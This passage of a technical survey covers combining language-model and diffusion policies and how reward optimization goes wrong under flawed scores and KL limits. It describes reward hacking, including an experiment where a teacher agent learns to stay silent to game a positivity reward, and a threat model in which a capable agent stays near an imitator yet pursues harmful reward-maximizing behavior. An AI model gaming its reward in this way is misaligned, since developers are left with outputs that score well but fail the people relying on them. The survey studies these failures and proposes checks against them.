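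Always keeping the response with the highest ρ would be a mistake, since the target includes responses on which the specialists disagree. In one test with small artificial policies, the token-by-token product had a total variation distance of 0.24 from the target. Picking the highest ρ among nine candidates raised the distance to 0.47, while Metropolis–Hastings with nine candidates reduced it to about 0.001. The paper also proves that Metropolis–Hastings is never farther from the target than importance resampling with the same number of candidates.

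The correction is valid only if the system computes ρ from each specialist's normalized probabilities, with the temperature settings it used for generation. Discarding unlikely tokens after combining the specialists, as many text generators do, makes the correction invalid because some target responses can never appear. The number of candidates needed can also grow exponentially with response length, by the critical-budget theorem described earlier.

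### Tests on mathematics and dialogue

Kurennoy and colleagues tuned two specialists from a small Gemma model, one for correct answers and one for short answers. They combined them on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average length of the returned responses in tokens.

| Weight on accuracy | Token-by-token | Metropolis–Hastings, 3 candidates | Metropolis–Hastings, 17 candidates | Majority vote of 17 |
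|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.5%, 260 | 89.3%, 248 | 89.7%, 244 | 91.2%, 256 |
| 0.50 | 88.9%, 292 | 90.1%, 272 | 90.2%, 264 | 91.3%, 287 |
| 0.75 | 89.2%, 330 | 90.2%, 304 | 90.3%, 288 | 91.5%, 324 |

The correction made answers shorter and more accurate, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two extra candidates. Generating three candidates together took 16% to 20% longer than generating one. A majority vote was even more accurate, so it is a better use of the extra responses when only accuracy matters.

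The recorded agreement weights also show that the bias is large for real models. The 95% lower confidence bound on the average gap between the token-by-token product and the sequence-level product ranges from 0.7 to 1.6 nats, depending on the weights.

On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction with 17 candidates raised the harmlessness score by 0.04 to 0.09 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.08 to 0.11. The weighted total fell at two of the three weightings and didn't change measurably at the third. A lower total is compatible with the theory, because the sequence-level product maximizes the weighted score minus a KL penalty, not the score alone, and does so only if the specialists are optimal.

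### Nearly optimal specialists can combine badly

Real specialists are never exactly optimal. If every specialist's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal values, the shortfall identity limits the loss from combining them to 2βL, for positive weights that add up to one. But training mostly corrects errors on responses a specialist writes often, and the product of their distributions can give high probability to responses that each specialist rarely writes.

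A construction by Kurennoy and colleagues shows how bad this can be, using three possible responses and two specialists with equal weights. Each optimal specialist gives about 99% probability to its top response, 1% to the other specialist's top response, and one in a million to the third response. If training swaps the two small probabilities in each specialist, the shortfall identity puts each one only 0.09β below its optimum, which a developer might easily accept. The product of the optimal specialists splits nearly all its probability evenly between the two top responses and gives the third about five in a million. The product of the flawed specialists gives the third response 83%, because it is the only response to which neither specialist assigns a one-in-a-million probability.

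Better sampling doesn't help in this case, because the target is wrong. Kurennoy and colleagues construct an example in which every extra Metropolis–Hastings candidate lowers the objective the developer cares about. Testing each specialist separately is therefore not enough, and the developer should sample from a product of specialists and score the results directly before relying on it.

### Predicting the result of training

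Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use specialists to predict what reinforcement learning on a new score would produce. A developer could then preview a constraint before paying for the training run. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred responses and score them with the new score.
2. Compute each specialist's log-ratio for every response. Multiplied by β, this is the score that the specialist implicitly optimizes.
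3. Subtract the average for each prompt from the scores and log-ratios, then find the weights with which the log-ratios best predict the new score.
4. Generate text with the token-by-token product, using those weights and including the reference policy.

About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough to estimate the weights well. On mathematics problems, PoEM was tested against models trained on three mixtures of a correctness score and a length score. Given the mixture weights, it predicted the trained models' accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and their average response length to within 15 tokens. The best single specialist missed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

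The larger tests used specialists tuned from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The error in the table is 0 when the prediction matches the trained policy's gain in score and 1 when it does no better than the reference policy. The last column counts the predictions that were closer to the trained policy, in KL divergence, than the reference policy was. These predictions used the true mixture weights, unlike those behind the errors in the second column.

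| Specialists | Median error, fitted weights | Median error, second training run | Closer than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 20 measures of writing style | 0.28 | 0.12 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, the same 20 measures | 0.19 | 0.17 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 0.05 | not run | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.07 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The DPO specialists are the exception. Combining them reproduced most of the gain in score, but usually not the trained policy's behavior. They had learned offline, from fixed pairs of responses written by the reference model, while the other specialists learned from their own samples. The score alone is not enough to judge a combination, because two policies can behave differently and still get the same score.

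For the first two rows, Hamidieh and colleagues also multiplied the combined log-ratio by a factor calculated from how much the specialists overlap. They needed this adjustment because GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the score, so a policy trained on a mixture moves about as far from the reference as a single specialist does. A weighted average of specialists moves less, because their changes partly cancel.

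### When the new score is not a mixture of the old ones

A new constraint is rarely a weighted sum of the scores a developer has already trained on. The developer may still be able to meet it by combining the trained models, because different scores often change a model in similar ways. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of ten specialists in turn. The other nine specialists' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the held-out specialist's log-ratio, while their scores explained only 50% of the variation in its score.

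To check in advance whether a prediction will work, they compute a coverage score, which is the share of the variation in the new score that the specialists' log-ratios explain on prompts not used for fitting. It measures what the specialists can express together, not how much probability the reference policy gives to a behavior.

The researchers counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in score and ended up no closer to the trained policy than the reference was. For the writing-style specialists, they counted a held-out score as covered if its coverage was above 0.3. For the ten specialists above, coverage was always below 0.3, so they split the scores at the median and counted the upper half as covered. Of the 23 predictions for covered scores, 3 failed, all with DPO specialists. Of the other 27 predictions, 15 failed. Increasing the strength of the combination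 didn't fix the predictions for poorly covered scores. The threshold doesn't transfer between collections of specialists, however. Predictions for the four reward models recovered more than half of the gain despite coverage near zero, because those reward models largely agree with one another.

The coverage score can also miss a rare response that earns a very high score. If the sample contains no such response, the coverage score does not change, even though training might find that response and make it common.

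Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how much token-by-token bias affected their predictions. For responses of 96 tokens, the token-by-token product was 0.6 to 2.7 nats from the sequence-level product, and the gap grew with the number of specialists. But correcting for the bias changed the score by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and the sequence-level product was farther from the trained policy than the token-by-token product was in all six settings. The sequence-level product is the right target when the specialists are optimal, but these specialists came from short training runs, so matching their product exactly didn't bring the prediction closer to the trained policy.

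### Mixing policies during training

Specialists trained separately do not learn from the text that their combination writes. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the policies during training. Its method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each score and one negative policy to produce responses that fail on any of the scores. At each token, PRISM adds the positive policies' weighted log-probabilities and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's. All of these policies learn from responses written by the combined policy. They share one network and differ in a short learned prefix, so the system can run them as a batch.

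The usual alternative adds the scores together before each training step. Liang and colleagues argue that conflicting scores then interfere with each other in every update. They compared the two approaches on science questions, using one score for correctness and others for following a required format. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both correct and properly formatted. The baseline is the best of three methods that combine scores.

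| Model | ScienceQA: baseline | PRISM | GPQA: baseline | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 58.0 | 68.5 | 9.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 76.3 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 84.0 | 84.1 | 27.5 | 28.6 |

PRISM's advantage is large for the first model and small for the last. For the first model, it comes mostly from formatting. On GPQA, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best baseline, but the share of correct answers was 33% for PRISM and 31% for the baseline. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8 points for the second model, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match the numbers it averages. Recalculating that average the way they calculate the others gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

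PRISM's derivation omits the factor F when it moves from complete responses to single tokens, so the mixture is not the sequence-level product either. Training on the mixture's own text may compensate for some of the resulting errors at the weights used in training. If users later change the weights, they get a mixture that was not used in training.

### Combining image generators

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image. This prediction gives the direction that would make the image more probable at that noise level. To get images that satisfy two models, people often add their predictions, which seems equivalent to multiplying the models' probabilities.

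Adding the predictions gives the right direction for the product of the two noisy distributions, but the sampler needs the direction for the product of the clean distributions with noise added afterward, which is generally different. Suppose each model generates a single number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The normalized product of the two curves has variance 0.5, and adding noise with variance 1 raises this to 1.5. If we add the noise first, each curve has variance 2 and their normalized product has variance 1.

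The error persists to the end of sampling. Starting from heavy noise, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step finishes with a variance of about 0.33 instead of 0.5. A deterministic sampler finishes with almost no variance, so all its outputs are nearly identical. In this example, averaging the predictions instead of adding them would correctly give the average of the two models' scores, but only because both curves have the same spread.

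For weights that add up to one, Hamidieh and colleagues derive the missing term. The correct prediction of the clean image is the weighted average of the specialists' predictions plus

σ² × (gradient of log F with respect to the noisy image)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. F is again the agreement between the specialists about what follows, with the noisy image in place of the text so far and the possible clean images in place of the continuations. Leaving this term out ignores whether a small change to the noisy image would make the specialists agree more. The term vanishes as the noise disappears, but by then the earlier steps have already determined most of the image.

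Hamidieh and colleagues tried the plain weighted average on 13 specialists tuned from Stable Diffusion. They held out one specialist and fitted the weights on the others to match its noise predictions. The combination reproduced visible effects of the held-out specialist, such as stronger colors and finer texture. This shows that the other specialists can express the change, but it doesn't show that a developer could predict the change from a score.

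Feynman–Kac correctors fix the bias by generating many images in parallel and weighting them (Mattar and Freedman, 2026, *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*). The developer first chooses a sequence of distributions that leads from noise to the desired product. The combined predictions move the images, but not exactly along this sequence, so the weights must correct the difference. A formula gives the rate at which the desired probability rises or falls beyond what the movement accounts for, and each image accumulates this amount in its log-weight. The system periodically redraws the images in proportion to their weights, as sequential Monte Carlo does with partial responses. In the bell-curve example, numbers farther from zero get larger weights, which restores the missing spread. The weighted samples approach the correct product as the number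 of images grows.

The original correctors needed a separate derivation for each kind of combination. Mattar and Freedman give one formula that also covers mixtures and ratios of models, and it can include a score. The formula requires tracking every model's probability for each image as the image changes, which for large images means relying on random estimates. They tested the method on bell curves with known answers, which it matched closely, and on models trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. These tests don't show how many images a large generator would need to process in parallel.

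## When the constraint's score or the reference policy is wrong

The earlier sections mostly assumed that the score measures what the developer wants and that the reference policy is safe to stay close to, but either assumption can fail. A classifier for home addresses will miss some of them, and reweighting then moves probability toward the answers that contain them. A reference policy trained to imitate careful people may still give some probability to actions those people would never take.

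### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when the score is wrong. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized language models against a second, imperfect one. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the imperfect score kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

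For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the imperfect model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger. A policy with about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has therefore lost its whole gain. Best-of-N improved and then declined at smaller divergences than reinforcement learning did. Adding a KL penalty raised the imperfect score at a given divergence but had no measurable effect on the gold score there, so it did no more good than stopping training early.

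*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for response length during training didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that where the peak occurs must depend on how many human comparisons were used to build the score. A KL budget that suits one scorer may therefore be too large for another.

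### Heavy-tailed errors

Some scoring errors reduce the gain in quality but never make quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, at every KL divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result is very different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

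For example, suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5. Now raise the share of responses above t to 10/t, and keep the original proportions within each group:

| Threshold t | Share above t, before | Share above t, after | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 nats |
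| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 nats |

The responses above t have an average score of 1.5t, so they add about 15 to the overall average whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the log of the factor by which their probability increased. This log grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks as t grows. If the high scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. With a lighter tail, where the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the KL divergence of the same change is about 10 nats however large t is.

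In the first section's terms, the normalizer is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum. Capping the score makes the normalizer finite, but this is enough only if the cap is low compared with β. If one response in a million is faulty and scores 20β more than the others, the reweighted policy produces it 99.8% of the time. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can do harm when extreme values are real, as with a trading program's gains and losses.

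Their theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. They looked at the scores of two open reward models and found that their tails were mostly light. A search for token sequences with extreme scores had little success. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from that search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score.

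Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality instead. In one of their examples, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The scorer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to responses within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so raising the score cutoff never brings average quality above 1.

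Whether future scorers will have heavy-tailed errors is an open question. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter asks why errors should have heavier tails than quality. The reply is that reinforcement learning often reaches very high scores by exploiting flaws, though errors might be smaller if the scorer is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating it.

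### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Suppose the reference policy writes a plain answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and a defective answer 0.1% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The scorer rates the plain and good answers correctly but gives the defective one a score of 1.

| N | Defective answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.26 |
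| 10 | 1.0% | 0.59 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

More candidates help at first because they make a good answer likely. Beyond about 40, additional candidates mainly increase the chance of drawing a defective answer, which is always selected if drawn.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average scoring error is. Let ε be the score's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For every large enough N, there are cases where best-of-N loses at least about √N × ε in true quality compared with a good policy that the reference covers well. The loss grows at the same rate if one response in N is bad and the scorer overrates it by √N × ε. The root-mean-square error is then ε, and best-of-N draws at least one such response about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the scorer only has to overrate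 1% of responses by 0.5.

They also give an upper limit on the loss, which for scores between 0 and 1 is C/N + √N × ε, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C is the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison. The first term is the risk of drawing too few good responses, and the second is the risk of selecting a response because of an error in its score. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about 160 and the limit is about 0.19. The unavoidable loss from the section on coverage is only about √C × ε, or 0.03 here, and best-of-N can't reach that level in general, even with the best N.

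### Reweighting linearly instead of exponentially

Huang, Block and colleagues reach the lower figure by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ × average under π_ref of [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

This equals (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the new policy itself. The average scoring error under a policy is at most √C × ε, so the penalty limits the harm from scoring errors. A KL penalty doesn't, because KL divergence can stay small while C becomes very large.

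The best policy under the new penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the score. For the three kinds of answer above, the two penalties give:

| β | Defective, KL | Quality, KL | Defective, chi-squared | Quality, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.73 | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.52 | 1.4% | 0.79 |
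| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 2.0% | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 11% | 0.71 |

The same β doesn't give the KL and chi-squared penalties the same strength, so the fair comparison is between each penalty's best result. KL reaches at most 0.73 and needs a carefully chosen β, while chi-squared reaches 0.79 and stays close to that over a wide range of β. But once β falls to 0.0002, chi-squared also produces only defective answers.

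Reweighting changes the average of any quantity by that quantity's covariance with the weight, measured under the reference policy. If the weight is linear in the score, true quality changes by the covariance of score and quality divided by β. Any positive correlation between the two then guarantees an improvement, however the score's errors are distributed, as long as β is large enough that the formula sets no weights to zero. The exponential weights used in KL reweighting don't guarantee an improvement. In the example, KL reweighting at β = 0.02 ruins the policy even though score and quality have a correlation of 0.98.

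*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a related guarantee for agents that act over many steps. Its penalty compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength should be the score's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the score's correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. That is 0.44 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for 0.5. In simulated tasks with flawed rewards, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often earned more true reward. A note added to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that was later expanded into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, also concludes that chi-squared works where KL doesn't.

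To sample from the linear policy at run time, Huang, Block and colleagues draw a batch of responses, estimate λ from their scores, and then use rejection sampling. The number of draws needed grows roughly as the score's range divided by β. With exponential weights, it can grow as the exponential of that ratio. For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, that means about 10 draws for the linear policy and 22,000 for exponential weights. Extra draws make the sample more accurate without making the selection more aggressive, because β alone sets the strength. Soft best-of-N also sets the strength separately from the number of draws, but its exponential target may itself be bad.

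They compared this method, which they call inference-time pessimism, with best-of-8,192 on two sets of math problems. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models, ordered from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | Pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
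| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favors pessimism, since the researchers chose the best β but fixed N at a large value.

When the score is right, caution lowers average quality. If the rare answer in the example did have a quality of 1, KL reweighting at β = 0.02 would reach an average quality of almost 1.00, and best-of-1,000 would reach 0.93. Chi-squared at β = 0.02 would reach only 0.80, because it would produce the best answer just 2% of the time.

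### Best-of-Tails and SLOP

Two methods from 2026 try to be cautious only where it's necessary. Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, chooses a different penalty for each prompt. It gives a response with score r the weight

[1 + (α − 1) × r/β]^(1/(α − 1))

The weight is linear in r when α = 2 and approaches exp(r/β) as α approaches 1. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 11 times the weight of one that scores 0 when α = 2, 36 times when α = 1.5, and 22,026 times in the exponential limit.

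To set α, the method looks at how closely the top scores crowd toward the maximum possible score. If many responses score near the maximum, α moves toward 2. If high scores are rare, α moves toward 1, because a timid rule would seldom pick out the few good responses. (Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", which isn't what Kwa and colleagues mean by the term.)

The tests of Best-of-Tails used three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-N often lost accuracy as the number of candidates grew, and the linear rule often stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. In others, it matched whichever of the two worked better with the reward model. The estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

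The method uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent response from a rare error. It also doesn't become less conservative when the scorer is accurate. In the experiments, the parameter that controls α was set to the median crowding across prompts, so α is at least 1.5 for half of the prompts even with a perfect scorer.

SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) uses a small set of correct answers to weight each model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino raise the reference policy's probability and each scorer's exponentiated score to separate powers, multiply the results, and fit the powers to maximize true quality on these calibration examples. In one test, they paired a vision-language model with an artificial scorer for multiple-choice questions. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its fitted power turned negative,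 so the combination favored answers the scorer rated low.

A second test combined four small language models on GSM8K. One model generated the candidate responses, and all four scored each candidate by the probability they assigned to it. The researchers fitted the powers on 200 questions and measured accuracy on the other 1,119. SLOP here means picking the candidate with the highest combined score.

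| Model writing the candidates | One response | Best version of best-of-N | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP did better with the three weaker models and made no difference with the strongest. When a single score is already good, SLOP adds little accuracy but still requires a calibration set and running every model on every candidate. The fitted powers also depend on the quality of the 200 examples. If those contain no instance of a rare defect, the fit can't correct for it.

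### Reference policies that imitate a trusted one

All of these methods take the reference policy as a safe starting point. Language models usually get theirs by predicting human text, so the reference policy is an approximation of people and not the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that staying close to such an approximation may not keep a capable agent safe. Their argument has four premises:

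1. An imitator has limited data about the trusted person. In new situations, it has to leave some probability on actions that the person would never take.
2. Optimization can greatly increase that probability at a limited KL cost.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, along the lines of "search for whatever earns the most reward".
4. A Bayesian imitator that favors simple explanations gives simple behaviors more probability than complicated ones, so it is especially slow to rule them out.

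A policy can therefore earn nearly maximal reward and stay close to the imitator, yet behave in a way the trusted person never would. This is dangerous if the reward is flawed so that only harmful behavior earns close to the maximum. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, based on earlier work.

The direction of the KL divergence matters. Training an imitator makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(new policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(new policy ‖ trusted). If the trusted person never does X and the imitator does it 1% of the time, KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(new policy ‖ trusted) is infinite for a new policy identical to the imitator.

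The second premise is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful behavior a probability of one in a million. A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to show that behavior 76% of the time. Even a budget of 0.22 nats, which is just enough to enforce a ban that the reference policy already obeys in 80% of cases, would allow the behavior 2.4% of the time.

The theorem combines the premises using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For every hypothesis about the trusted person, there is a second one that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and pure reward-seeking afterward. Both fit the existing data equally well. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−20 of the first's, so a policy that follows it after the event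 has a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats from then on. The theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1, so capping the score doesn't help.

More data rules out twins that depend on familiar events, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget therefore hardly increases with more training data.

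### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and was limited to a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model also gave more of them high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A separate language model judged the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

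Making conversations longer without changing the total KL budget left the share of empty turns about the same at 10 nats and increased it at 20. A developer should therefore look at the total KL divergence rather than the average per token, which was only 0.04 nats for the 10-nat budget.

The experiment supports the second premise and the claim that imitators leave simple behaviors easy to reach. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the third, because earning the most reward isn't what makes silence simple. They also didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way. A distance of 10 nats from real teachers would suggest that one in 22,000 real conversations looks like this, which they only judge to be implausible.

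The paper itself raises the objection that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. The experiment partly answers this, because ordinary training found a bad but harmless policy within 10 nats. The third premise and the assumption about flawed rewards remain the weakest parts of the argument. If the score is still accurate near its maximum, a policy that reaches the maximum is what the developer wanted.

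Changing the penalty helps only partly. A chi-squared penalty that holds C to 2 would keep the one-in-a-million behavior to about 0.1%, while a KL limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, would allow 6.8%. Limiting total variation distance is worse than either. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy under that limit raises only the probabilities of reward-maximizing actions, even when the reference is the trusted person.

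One proposal is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The imitator uses 80%, 10% and 0%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. Averaging the two hypotheses with equal weights would instead give C a probability of 2.5%.

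If the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than that person does. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the trusted person. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but someone must still be available to answer them. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

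### Checks while strengthening a constraint

A developer should keep at least one score out of both training and selection, and choose one whose errors differ from those of the score being optimized. Adding similar scorers helps little. Under a formula from Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, ten equally good scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. A scorer built from different training data or different human raters, or a program that checks facts, will help more than a second copy of the same reward model. If the developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score has been optimized too, and the final check needs new data.

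People should also read the strengthened policy's responses to prompts not used in tuning. In the example with defective answers, an audit of 200 reference responses would miss the defect 82% of the time. But the defect appears in 63% of best-of-1,000 outputs, so reading ten of them would almost certainly reveal it. Reading the highest-scoring candidates from a large batch is a quick way to find such errors before deployment.

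It is safest to strengthen the constraint in steps and record several quantities at each one:

- **Both scores.** If the optimized score keeps rising while the independent one levels off, the developer should go back a step.
- **The correlation between them among the highest-scoring responses.** It can vanish there while remaining high overall.
- **Total KL divergence and C.** A sharp rise in C with little change in KL means that the policy now depends on a few responses that were very rare before.
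- **Where the KL cost falls.** A large cost in the first few tokens followed by almost none suggests a switch to some simple pattern, like the teacher's silence.
- **Empty, repeated or nearly identical responses.** These are easy to count and need no scorer at all.
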